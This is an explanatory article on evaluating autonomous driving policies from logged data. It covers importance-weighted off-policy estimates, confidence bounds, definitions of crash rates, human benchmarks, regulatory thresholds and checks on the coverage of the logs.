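# Evaluating autonomous driving policies from logged data and finding their rare safety-critical failures

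## Driving policies, logged data and what a confidence bound means

An autonomous vehicle drives by a *driving policy*, the rule or neural network that turns what the vehicle observes into steering, acceleration and braking. Developers revise this policy repeatedly, and before each release they want to know how the new version will drive. Testing it on the road takes a long time and is dangerous if the new version is worse than the old one. Developers can instead use records of past driving for *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating the performance of one policy from data that another policy produced. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) lists testing an automated driving system as one application, alongside choosing a patient's treatment and planning a student's curriculum. In all three, a bad trial can harm someone.

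Driving records are plentiful, as the title of Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) shows. But past versions of the software drove all of those miles, and it is difficult to learn from them how the next version will perform.

### One left turn at a junction

An unprotected left turn, in which the car has to find its own gap in the oncoming traffic, illustrates the basic terms. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, built such a turn in the driving simulator CARLA. The *state* is the position, heading and speed of the car and of the four nearest road users. The policy picks an *action* ten times a second. It either follows one of nine candidate paths, which differ in target speed and sideways offset, or brakes to a stop as soon as possible. A policy may choose partly at random, so $\pi(a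 \mid s)$ denotes the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$.

After each action comes a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. Zhou and colleagues subtract points for jerky motion, for drifting off the intended path and for departing from the target speed, and they add a penalty for a collision. The episode ends when the car has finished the turn, has hit something or has stood still for a long time. The full record of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*:

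$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, r_1, s_2, a_2, r_2, \ldots, s_T, a_T, r_T).$$

The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, possibly with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, also rescale it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t - R_-}{R_+ - R_-},$$

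where $R_-$ and $R_+$ are lower and upper limits on the sum. Say the worst possible turn scores −100 and the best scores 0. A turn that loses 10 points to waiting then has a return of 0.9, and a turn that loses 50 points to a hard swerve has a return of 0.5.

A single return is weak evidence of how well a policy drives, because the same policy meets different traffic every time. Developers therefore want the *expected performance*, the average return over all the trajectories the policy would produce, $\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \mid \pi]$. This average is only as good as the reward used to compute it. If developers set the collision penalty too low, a policy that cuts across oncoming cars to save four seconds can score higher than a safer one, and later statistical analysis won't correct that.

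### Why the logs are off-policy

Suppose the logs contain several thousand left turns by human drivers. The humans are the *behavior policy*, $\pi_b$, and the new software is the *evaluation policy*, $\pi_e$. The average return in the logs is a fair estimate of how well the humans turn left, but a poor one for the software, which may brake in a state where a human would have gone. These differences compound, because a car that brakes early reaches the junction later, faces a different gap in oncoming traffic, and so gets into states that the humans seldom saw.

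Logs from last month's software have the same defect, usually in a milder form, because successive versions tend to take mostly the same actions. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how Waymo handles this in its release reviews. Reviewers combine test data from the version under review with road data from earlier approved versions, as long as those versions remain "behaviorally relevant". The confidence each kind of data deserves depends partly on how much the software has changed.

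Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, studied the case where the logged driver is human, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recorded in roughly nine-second segments. The human driver is their behavior policy, and they trained their evaluation policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error on a reward). They use "audit blind spots" for situations that the evaluation policy often enters but the logs barely cover. If the human drivers never entered such a situation, more logs from them will not help.

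### The importance weight

Where the logs do cover what the new policy would do, one can correct for the difference by counting some records more heavily than others. The *importance weight* of a trajectory is its probability under the evaluation policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy. Each of these probabilities is a long product. It contains the chance of the starting state, the chance of each action given the state, and the chance of each next state given the state and action. The starting state and the response of the traffic do not depend on who is driving, so those factors appear above and below the line and cancel. Only the action probabilities remain:

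$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_e)}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The estimate of $\rho(\pi_e)$ is the average of $w(\tau) R(\tau)$ over the logged trajectories. Computing it doesn't require a model of how oncoming drivers behave, which makes the method attractive for driving.

Shrink the left turn to a single decision. An oncoming car is at a middling distance, and the driver either brakes or goes.

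| Action | Logged driver | New policy | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 0.9 |
| Go | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

Out of 100 records, about 20 show braking and 80 show going. The logged driver's average return is therefore (20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.58. The reweighted mean is (20 × 3 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.74, which matches the new policy's expected return calculated directly, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

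The agreement is exact here because the 100 records split in exactly the expected proportions, which real logs rarely do. The method is right on average but can be badly wrong on a single dataset. Ten records would contain two brakings on average, and a dataset with two again gives an estimate of 0.74. With one braking, the estimate drops to about 0.50, and with three it rises to about 0.99. Four brakings, which occur in roughly nine out of a hundred such datasets, give 1.23, which is more than the highest possible return.

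Longer trajectories make this worse, because the weight is a product. Eight seconds of driving at ten decisions a second means 80 ratios. The weight is about 2,000 if every ratio is 1.1 and about 0.0002 if every ratio is 0.9. A few trajectories then determine the whole estimate. Wang and colleagues point out that the variance grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory, which is called the "curse of horizon". In the driving audit by Li and colleagues, two standard estimators that rely on products of action ratios were so unstable that the researchers left them out of the results table. They relied instead on a variant that weights states and actions by how often each policy visits them.

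The cancellation above also assumes that $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is known and that traffic responds in deployment as it did in the logs. Software can record its own action probabilities as it drives, but analysts have to estimate them for human drivers. Li and colleagues had to reconstruct even the humans' actions from recorded motion, using a simplified model of how a car moves. Wang and colleagues warn that the place where a policy is deployed may differ from the place where the data was collected. Weights on the car's own actions don't correct for that difference.

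### What 95% confidence means

The 0.74 is a *point estimate*, a single best figure with no indication of how far off it may be. For a release decision that is too little. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) puts the requirement plainly: a high predicted value is insufficient, and one wants a lower bound that is correct with a level of confidence chosen beforehand. Formally, one picks a small error rate $\delta$, such as 0.05, and computes from the dataset $D$ a number $L(D)$ for which

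$$\Pr\big(L(D) \le \rho(\pi_e)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In this formula, the dataset is random, while the true performance $\rho(\pi_e)$ is fixed but unknown. If a thousand teams each collected their own logs from the same drivers and applied the same formula, on average no more than about 50 would get a bound above the true performance.

In the one-step example, the weighted returns are 2.7 for braking and 0.25 for going, with a standard deviation of 0.98, so the mean of 100 records has a standard error of about 0.098. The usual normal approximation gives a rough 95% lower bound of 0.74 − 1.645 × 0.098, or about 0.58, which is the same as the logged driver's score. A hundred records therefore give no assurance that the new policy is better, although the point estimate is well above the old score. With a thousand records and the same estimate of 0.74, the bound rises to about 0.69, which is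 reasonably good evidence for the new policy.

Thomas and colleagues report the same gap on a larger scale. On mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill, 100,000 trajectories gave a mean of 0.191 and a 95% lower bound of 0.154. They also studied a commercial decision, which of two classes of advertisement a website should show, using a simulator fitted to data from real visitors. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory. With 2 million trajectories, the lower bound for the proposed replacement was 0.077, an improvement so small that they thought it might not repay the cost of switching. With 5 million, the bound rose to 0.0803. The replacement's true figure was about 0.086 in both cases.

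People often misread such bounds. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) single out the most common mistake, which is to say that a particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth. A particular interval either contains the truth or doesn't, and the 95% describes how often intervals computed the same way would contain it over many repeated studies. Giving a probability for one particular interval would require further assumptions about which values were plausible before anyone saw the data. Training seems to help little. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and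 only about 2% rejected all six. Other researchers have criticized that questionnaire, so the 2% may be too low, but later surveys also found that large majorities accepted at least one false statement.

The long-run reading is the useful one for a release committee. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, meant them to guide action rather than to judge a single case. If a committee releases a policy only when the 95% lower bound on its performance exceeds a fixed threshold, at most 5% of its evaluations of policies whose true performance is below that threshold will end in approval.

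A confidence bound has its stated coverage only if its assumptions hold. Greenland and colleagues include the assumption, separate from the formula, that nobody chose which result to present by looking at the results. Development teams routinely make such choices. A team that computes 95% bounds for twenty candidate policies should be prepared for one of them to be too high, and if it releases the candidate with the highest bound, it is quite likely to pick that one. The team can avoid this problem by computing a new bound for the chosen policy on a fresh dataset.

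### Three questions about one policy

The bound applies to the average return, which doesn't show how performance varies between situations or how often the policy crashes. If the new policy's true expected return over all left turns is 0.74, it could have a return of 0.75 in 98% of situations and 0.25 in the remaining 2%, such as those with a cyclist behind a parked van. It could also crash once every 10,000 turns. If a crash scores 0 where an ordinary turn would have scored 0.9, the crashes lower the average by 0.00009, which no realistic bound on the mean would detect. So *how well the policy drives on average*, *in which scenarios it is unreliable* and *how often it fails badly* need separate answers.

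To evaluate a policy's average performance, researchers compute a lower confidence bound on its expected return. One method reweights logged trajectories, then applies either a concentration inequality (a formula that limits how far a sample mean is likely to differ from the true mean) or the bootstrap, which resamples the data. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses the bootstrap to bound a proposed policy's performance from the current policy's data. The other method simulates the new policy in a *transition model*, a learned model of how the traffic scene changes from one moment to the next.

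Developers can find unreliable scenarios by computing a separate bound for each one and treating a low value as a warning. Zhou and colleagues' "long-tail rate" is a score of this kind, not a frequency, despite its name. Severe failures require an actual frequency, such as crashes per mile. The cautious figure is then an upper bound, because the danger is in underestimating the rate. Developers get this bound by counting failures over many miles, or from simulations in which other road users misbehave more often than in reality, with weights on their behavior to correct for the difference.

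Waymo's published review criteria can accommodate all three. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria, including a predicted collision rate per million miles compared with a human benchmark, minimum scores for separate groups of conflict scenarios, and a special assessment of situations with high potential for injury. Waymo uses several criteria because, as its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) states, "no single metric or methodology can evaluate the AV safety on its own". Favarò and colleagues add that a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past, regardless of the averages. The company can also cap the mileage of a new version or release it to part of the fleet first, which is sensible when the estimate is good but its confidence bound is weak.

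In practice, developers define failure and set the highest acceptable failure rate before they estimate anything, because people who set the limit after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that the policy meets. They then check that the logs cover what the new policy would do. If they do, the developers compute a lower bound on the policy's average performance, and if it falls short, they need not evaluate the policy further. If the policy passes, they use bounds for individual scenarios to decide which ones to be suspicious of and test further. They estimate the failure rate last because it requires the most driving, real or simulated.

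## Defining a failure and the rate that is acceptable

A failure rate is the number of events divided by the amount of driving. Developers have to choose which events and which driving to count, and those choices can change the rate by a factor of more than a hundred, even for the same fleet over the same miles.

### Which events count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, reviewed the crash reports that operators of automated vehicles must send to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. They began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, incidents in which a human was driving, and events that hardly anyone would call a crash, such as running over small debris. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of the remaining 736 incidents to the police.

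Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736, over about 50 million miles. Their failure rate depends on which of the 372 count:

| Event counted | Number | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported crash on a public road | 372 | 7.4 |
| Reportable to police, including "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 |
| Clearly reportable to police | 25 | 0.50 |
| Reportable (or maybe), with a known injury | 14 | 0.28 |
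| Reportable (or maybe), with a serious injury | 2 | 0.04 |

Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 83% higher than that if every report counts, 68% lower if only the clear and "maybe" cases count, and 88% lower if only the clear cases count. Teoh and colleagues published the 68% figure, keeping the "maybe" cases to avoid understating Waymo's crash rate. Dividing the raw count of reports by the miles gives the 83% figure, but this is a bad comparison because people seldom call the police about a scraped bumper.

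The definition of a failure also depends on whose injuries and airbags count. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a data page that covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, reports 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, but only 0.05 in which one went off in the Waymo car. A developer that counted only airbags in its own cars would miss most of these crashes.

Definitions can also change while data is being collected. NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports in June 2025, so a count of reported crashes that spans that date may fall even if the driving has not changed.

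Because crashes are rare, developers also count near-crashes. *Time to collision* is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a car 20 meters behind another and gaining 10 meters a second has two seconds left. *Post-encroachment time* is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A near-crash is any encounter below a chosen cutoff, so the number of near-crashes depends largely on that cutoff. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of such measures on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Time to collision distinguished crashes from normal driving with an "area under the curve" of 0.832, which means that if one picks a crash and a normal stretch at random, the normal stretch looks more dangerous about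 one time in six. Following distance did somewhat better, at 0.883. Such measures can help rank situations, but they are too imprecise to replace a count of crashes, because normal stretches vastly outnumber crashes and near-crashes.

A *disengagement*, in which a safety driver takes over from the software, is an even weaker measure, because nervous drivers take over more often than relaxed ones and a driverless car has nobody to take over. But takeovers matter when attributing crashes. If a safety driver takes the wheel a moment before impact, a careless analyst would attribute the crash to the human, so Teoh and colleagues attributed such crashes to the automation.

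### Miles, trips and crashed vehicles

Most published rates are per million miles, but the event counted may be a crash or a crashed vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 5,930,496 police-reported crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An operator's records give a rate of crashed vehicles, because they list each time one of its cars was in a crash. Comparing that rate with the national 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the operator's cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

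Rates per trip suit a passenger who wants to know the risk of one ride, but they depend on whether empty miles are counted. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, there are 6.4 crashes per million five-mile rides, or 10.2 if the car also drives three empty miles to reach each passenger and those miles are counted. The choice matters because 31 of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Empty cars also lower the injury rate because they have no occupants who could be injured. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, though one that may reasonably count as a benefit to the public.

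Rates per scenario, such as crashes per million left turns, are the most useful to engineers. But calculating the left-turn crash rate for human drivers requires a count of their left turns, which public data do not include.

### Roads, fault and crashes nobody could avoid

The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. A failure rate holds only for that domain. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, but 22% of the human drivers' crashes happened on them, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data. They could not make the same adjustment for speed limits because nobody publishes miles driven by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones.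 A developer who adds freeways or snow to the domain needs to recalculate both the policy's rate and the human rate.

Counting only crashes that are the software's fault lowers the number again. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. That rate cannot fairly be compared with the human rate of 4.06, which includes crashes in which someone else hit the human driver. Leaving out the blameless crashes can also hide a defect. A car that brakes harder or earlier than the surrounding drivers expect will get hit from behind, and the driver behind will usually take the blame. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less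 often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, and the interval around the 40% figure just includes no difference.

Some crashes are unavoidable for any driver, such as when a speeding car runs a red light and hits a slower one from the side. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) excludes collisions that others cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent. Liu and colleagues also exclude unavoidable cases from their test of basic competence, but not from their separate estimate of the crash rate. The exclusion makes sense for a competence test, because a case that every driver fails can't be used to tell good drivers from bad ones. It is risky for a crash rate, because a car may have put itself in the position it could not escape, for example by lingering in a truck's blind spot, and because police records seldom allow the same exclusion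 for human drivers. It is safer to count every crash in the rate and record fault and avoidability separately.

### Building the human benchmark

A human benchmark starts from police records. Analysts count the vehicles in crashes of a given severity, in the area and on the types of road where the automated cars drive, divide by the miles that human drivers covered there, and then apply corrections.

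The largest correction to the human benchmark is for crashes that are never reported to police. Waymo uses an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so a recorded rate of 2.0 becomes 2.0 / 0.68, or 2.9. The correction for crashes with only property damage is much less certain. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, both from the same NHTSA study, which imply multiplying by 2.5 or by 3.3. Waymo doesn't correct the counts of airbag or serious-injury crashes, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. If some of these crashes do go unreported, the human benchmark is too low and the comparison is slightly biased against the software. This is a good reason to define failure by injury or airbag deployment, as is the fact that injuries matter more than dents.

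Teoh and colleagues instead left the human figures unchanged and removed from the automated figures the crashes they judged a human would not have reported. That judgment is subjective, but NHTSA's data provide some check on it. They listed police involvement for 68% of the crashes the researchers called reportable and 16% of those they did not.

The benchmark must also match where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet with 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8 crashes per million miles. This is importance weighting applied to districts instead of actions. Waymo adjusts for location in a similar way but cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

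Because of these choices, an "as safe as a human" limit for one city could be five times as high under one respectable method as under another. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues took the whole urban area, while Waymo takes the counties it serves and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

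The ratio of the software's crash rate to the human rate varies much less between estimates than the absolute rates do. Over all cities, Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's injury crashes 81% below the human rate and Waymo puts them 82% below, although the periods differ and the absolute rates Waymo reports for both its software and humans are more than twice as high. It is therefore safer to set an acceptance threshold as a fraction of a benchmark calculated the same way as the software's rate than as a number of crashes per mile.

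Most operators do not publish their mileage, so their crash rates cannot be calculated. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, using a strict and a loose definition of "reportable" to bound the result. This comparison can show which crash types make up an unusual share of a fleet's crashes, but not whether the fleet crashes too often.

### Rival ideas of "safe enough"

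Even a perfect benchmark leaves open how the policy should compare with it. The least demanding answer is that the policy should do better than the average driver. Its technical name is *positive risk balance*, and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) traces its growing popularity to recommendations that the German Ethics Commission made in 2017. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* puts it as

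$$k_s \cdot \lambda_{x,\text{system}} < \lambda_{x,\text{human}},$$

where $\lambda_x$ is the rate of injuries at severity level $x$, and a factor $k_s$ above 1 demands a margin. The inequality must hold at each of three injury levels, so a system can't pay for extra deaths with fewer bruises.

The average driver's crash rate is an attractive benchmark because it can be measured. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects in its title that this bar is too low. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues concede that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Some advocates raise the bar by choosing better human drivers for the comparison. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines positive risk balance against a state-of-the-art human-driven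 vehicle. A stricter benchmark would change little for Waymo so far. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for those in the newest cars. But a policy that only just beats the average could fail the stricter benchmark, since the same figures imply that the newest cars have about a fifth fewer injury claims than the average.

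A stricter principle requires the software to be as safe as a *competent and careful* driver. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 and British law both use this standard. It fits what people expect of a professional, and it removes drunk drivers from the comparison. But nobody knows such a driver's crash rate, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo has a model of this driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict), and can compare its software with the model in individual simulated conflicts, but it says it cannot readily turn the model into a per-mile benchmark. The principle is therefore easier to apply to single scenarios than to a fleet.

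Industry standards and regulators mostly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This definition covers problems that a crash rate leaves out, such as a car stranded on a fast road or a known defect that hasn't yet hurt anyone. But "unreasonable" has no agreed measure. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU and UN texts it examined use the term consistently but leave unclear which kinds of harm it includes. In practice, the developer mostly judges what is unreasonable. At Waymo, everyone involved in setting the targets works for the company. According to Favarò and colleagues, the specialists responsible for each method propose targets, a committee of senior leaders reviews them and a Safety Board approves them, all before the evaluation begins.

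Any of these principles can apply to the total alone or also to each scenario. Separate limits are useful because a good total can hide a poor result in one scenario. In the data of Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's overall crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, but the ratio for crashes with cyclists was 1.19. That ratio came from only three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so it is no evidence that the cars were worse around cyclists. Still, someone checking only the total would not have known to investigate. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes rejecting a system that fails a prescribed test, without considering its total risk. Waymo's release criteria combine both kinds of limit, with a minimum score that varies by scenario group.

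Separate limits can reject a good policy by chance. If a good policy faces 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of failing it by bad luck, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. Separate limits may also block a policy that would save lives overall because it is slightly worse in one situation. Even so, it is better to use separate limits together with a total, provided that a policy that fails a scenario check is tested further before it is rejected. A policy that fails a prescribed test of elementary competence, however, should not be deployed.

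### What the standards and laws require

None of the main industry standards sets an acceptable crash rate. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera misreading a scene. It has developers set acceptance criteria, and Favarò and colleagues note that these may be qualitative or quantitative. UL 4600 covers the *safety case*, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough, and also leaves the number to the developer. Favarò and colleagues publish Waymo's release criteria without the targets, and say that industry and regulators still need to agree on minimum benchmarks.

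The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules on June 24, 2026, in two forms. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries to write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognize one another's approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties: an audited safety management system, credible test environments, monitoring after release, and driving at least as good as a competent human's. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the aim is to prevent deaths and injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so the goal itself excludes unavoidable crashes. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft avoids a single performance number, and the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that it relies more on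 management systems and safety cases than on pass/fail tests. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but a notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to treaty members on July 30 still called No. 185 a draft, so it may not bind anyone yet.

The EU comes closest to specifying an acceptable rate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in force with amendments from March 2026, has manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, with human driving as the baseline. As adopted in 2022, it offers an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show an absence of unreasonable risk. Because the figure is per hour, the equivalent rate per mile depends on speed. It is one death per 300 million miles at an average of 30 mph, and one per 150 million at 15 mph.

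In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

The United States has no federal limit either. NHTSA requires crash reports, and its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the UN text could take effect there only after a separate national process. The agency is also rewriting its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

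China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. A Chinese delegate told the UN working group that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The provisions that GlobalAutoRegs describes cover how the car must behave, such as reaching a safe state when a human fails to take over, and don't set a permitted number of crashes.

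A developer in December 2026 therefore still has to choose its own threshold and defend it.

### Dividing a crash budget among scenarios

Suppose a developer settles on at most 3 police-reportable crashes per million miles, about a quarter below the human 4.06. To judge left turns separately, it needs a limit per turn. If $B$ is the total budget per mile, $a_i$ the share that goes to scenario $i$, and $n_i$ the number of times the car meets that scenario per mile, the limit per encounter is

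$$\ell_i = \frac{a_i B}{n_i}.$$

Suppose left turns get a tenth of the crash budget, or 0.3 crashes per million miles. A car that turns left once every 5 miles makes 200,000 left turns in a million miles, so the acceptable rate is 0.3 / 200,000, or 1.5 crashes per million left turns.

The limit per turn depends heavily on how often the car turns left. In a dense district with a left turn every 2 miles, it tightens to 0.6 per million turns. If the route planner avoids left turns, so that one comes every 20 miles, it loosens to 6 per million. The total per mile is the same in both cases, but a person in an oncoming car faces ten times the risk per turn in the second. A developer who finds that unacceptable can add a fixed ceiling per turn.

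Giving left turns a tenth of the budget is also a choice. One could copy the human crash pattern, but crashes differ in severity. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* multiplies exposure, crash probability and consequences for each scenario and adds up the results. A budget set in those terms would give left turns a smaller share, because they tend to produce side impacts. Teoh and colleagues found that 72% of these "T-bone" crashes were reportable, against 11% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. Part of the budget should also be reserved for ordinary driving and for scenarios that nobody has listed. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

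At 1.5 crashes per million turns, a log of 5,000 left turns would contain 0.0075 crashes on average. Both a policy at the limit and one ten times worse would therefore probably produce a log with no crashes.

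## Checking whether the logs can support the evaluation

Five thousand left turns are too few to measure a crash rate, but they may be enough to estimate a new policy's average return, depending on what the logged drivers did. The importance-weighting formula produces a number from any log, even one that contains nothing relevant to the new policy, so developers should examine the log before they compute a bound. They should check whether the logged drivers ever did what the new policy would do, how accurate the drivers' action probabilities are, how many records carry most of the weight, and whether the drivers reacted to something missing from the log. If the log fails any of these checks, developers should narrow the claim or get other data before continuing.

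### Coverage

*Coverage* means that wherever the new policy might take an action, the logged drivers sometimes took it too:

$$\pi_e(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_b(a \mid s) > 0.$$

Importance weighting is not right on average if the logging policy never takes some of the actions the new policy would take, as *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) explains. The logs need to cover those actions only in states that the new policy would reach. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a given policy therefore takes less coverage than finding the best one.

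The condition fails when the new policy takes an action that the logged driver never took. In the earlier one-step example, the logged driver either braked or went. Suppose the new policy brakes with probability 0.6, goes with probability 0.3, and creeps into the junction with probability 0.1. The policy's true expected return is 0.78 if creeping has a return of 0.9, and 0.69 if creeping causes a crash with a return of 0. The weighted average is 0.69 in both cases, because an action with no records adds nothing to the sum. Analysts often divide by the total weight instead of the number of records, which makes the estimate steadier. Here that gives 0.77 in both cases, which is well above the true value if creeping causes crashes.

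The mean weight can reveal gaps in coverage. Its expected value is 1 with full coverage but 0.9 in this example, and the difference of 0.1 is the probability of creeping. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) includes checking that the mean weight is close to 1 among its diagnostics.

A deterministic planner always takes the same action in the same state, which causes problems whether it produced the log or is the policy being evaluated. If the logged software was deterministic, the log shows one action per state and has no information about the alternatives. If the new policy is deterministic, a trajectory gets a weight of zero unless the logged driver made the same choice at every step. Suppose the logged driver is a human who agrees with the planner 90% of the time, independently at each step. In a ten-second turn with ten decisions a second, they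 would agree at every step about once in 38,000 turns, so a log of 5,000 turns would probably contain no usable trajectory. With continuous steering angles, exact agreement practically never happens.

Developers can check coverage for a fixed rule by counting. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) applies this check to rules for discharging patients from intensive care. Wherever the rule prescribes discharge, the records must contain at least one discharge, and likewise for keeping the patient. For left turns, developers can group the logged states by gap, oncoming speed and the presence of pedestrians, and count how often drivers in each group did what the planner would do. If none did, that is a reason to stop the evaluation, at least for that group. A single example passes the check but is still far too little for an estimate. For future logs, developers can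 have the software choose at random among maneuvers they consider equally safe, and record the probabilities.

### Action probabilities for human drivers

With human logs, the bottom half of every ratio is an estimate. Graves, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning robust driving policies without online exploration*, obtained theirs by training a classifier to tell recorded actions from actions drawn uniformly at random. If $g(a,s)$ is the classifier's probability that an action is a recorded one, and $\eta$ is the uniform density, the estimate is

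$$\hat{\pi}_b(a \mid s) = \frac{g(a,s)}{1 - g(a,s)}\, \eta(a \mid s).$$

An action that the classifier considers 80% likely to be real therefore gets four times the uniform density.

Small errors in these probabilities can greatly distort the estimated value. In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) found that, in a simulated 15-step navigation task, an average error of 0.06 could shift the estimated value by more than 50%. The errors also compound, and in the worst case the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps, according to *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018). For example, if the estimated probability is 1% too low at each of 100 steps, the trajectory's weight is about 2.7 times too large.

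Raghu and colleagues also compared ways of estimating the probabilities, using records of sepsis treatment in intensive care. A neural network was often confidently wrong, especially for the sickest patients, who were also the rarest. A simpler method, which finds the most similar past states and counts what the doctors did there, came closer to the reference probabilities. This comparison favors the simpler method because the reference was also an average over similar patients, but the simpler method also gave better value estimates, with a mean squared error of 2.48 against 4.04 in one test. Models fitted to driving logs probably have the same weakness as the neural network, since dangerous situations are rare in those logs too. Developers should check on held-out drives that drivers brake about 20% of the time when the model predicts a 20% chance of braking, and should repeat the check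 on dangerous situations alone.

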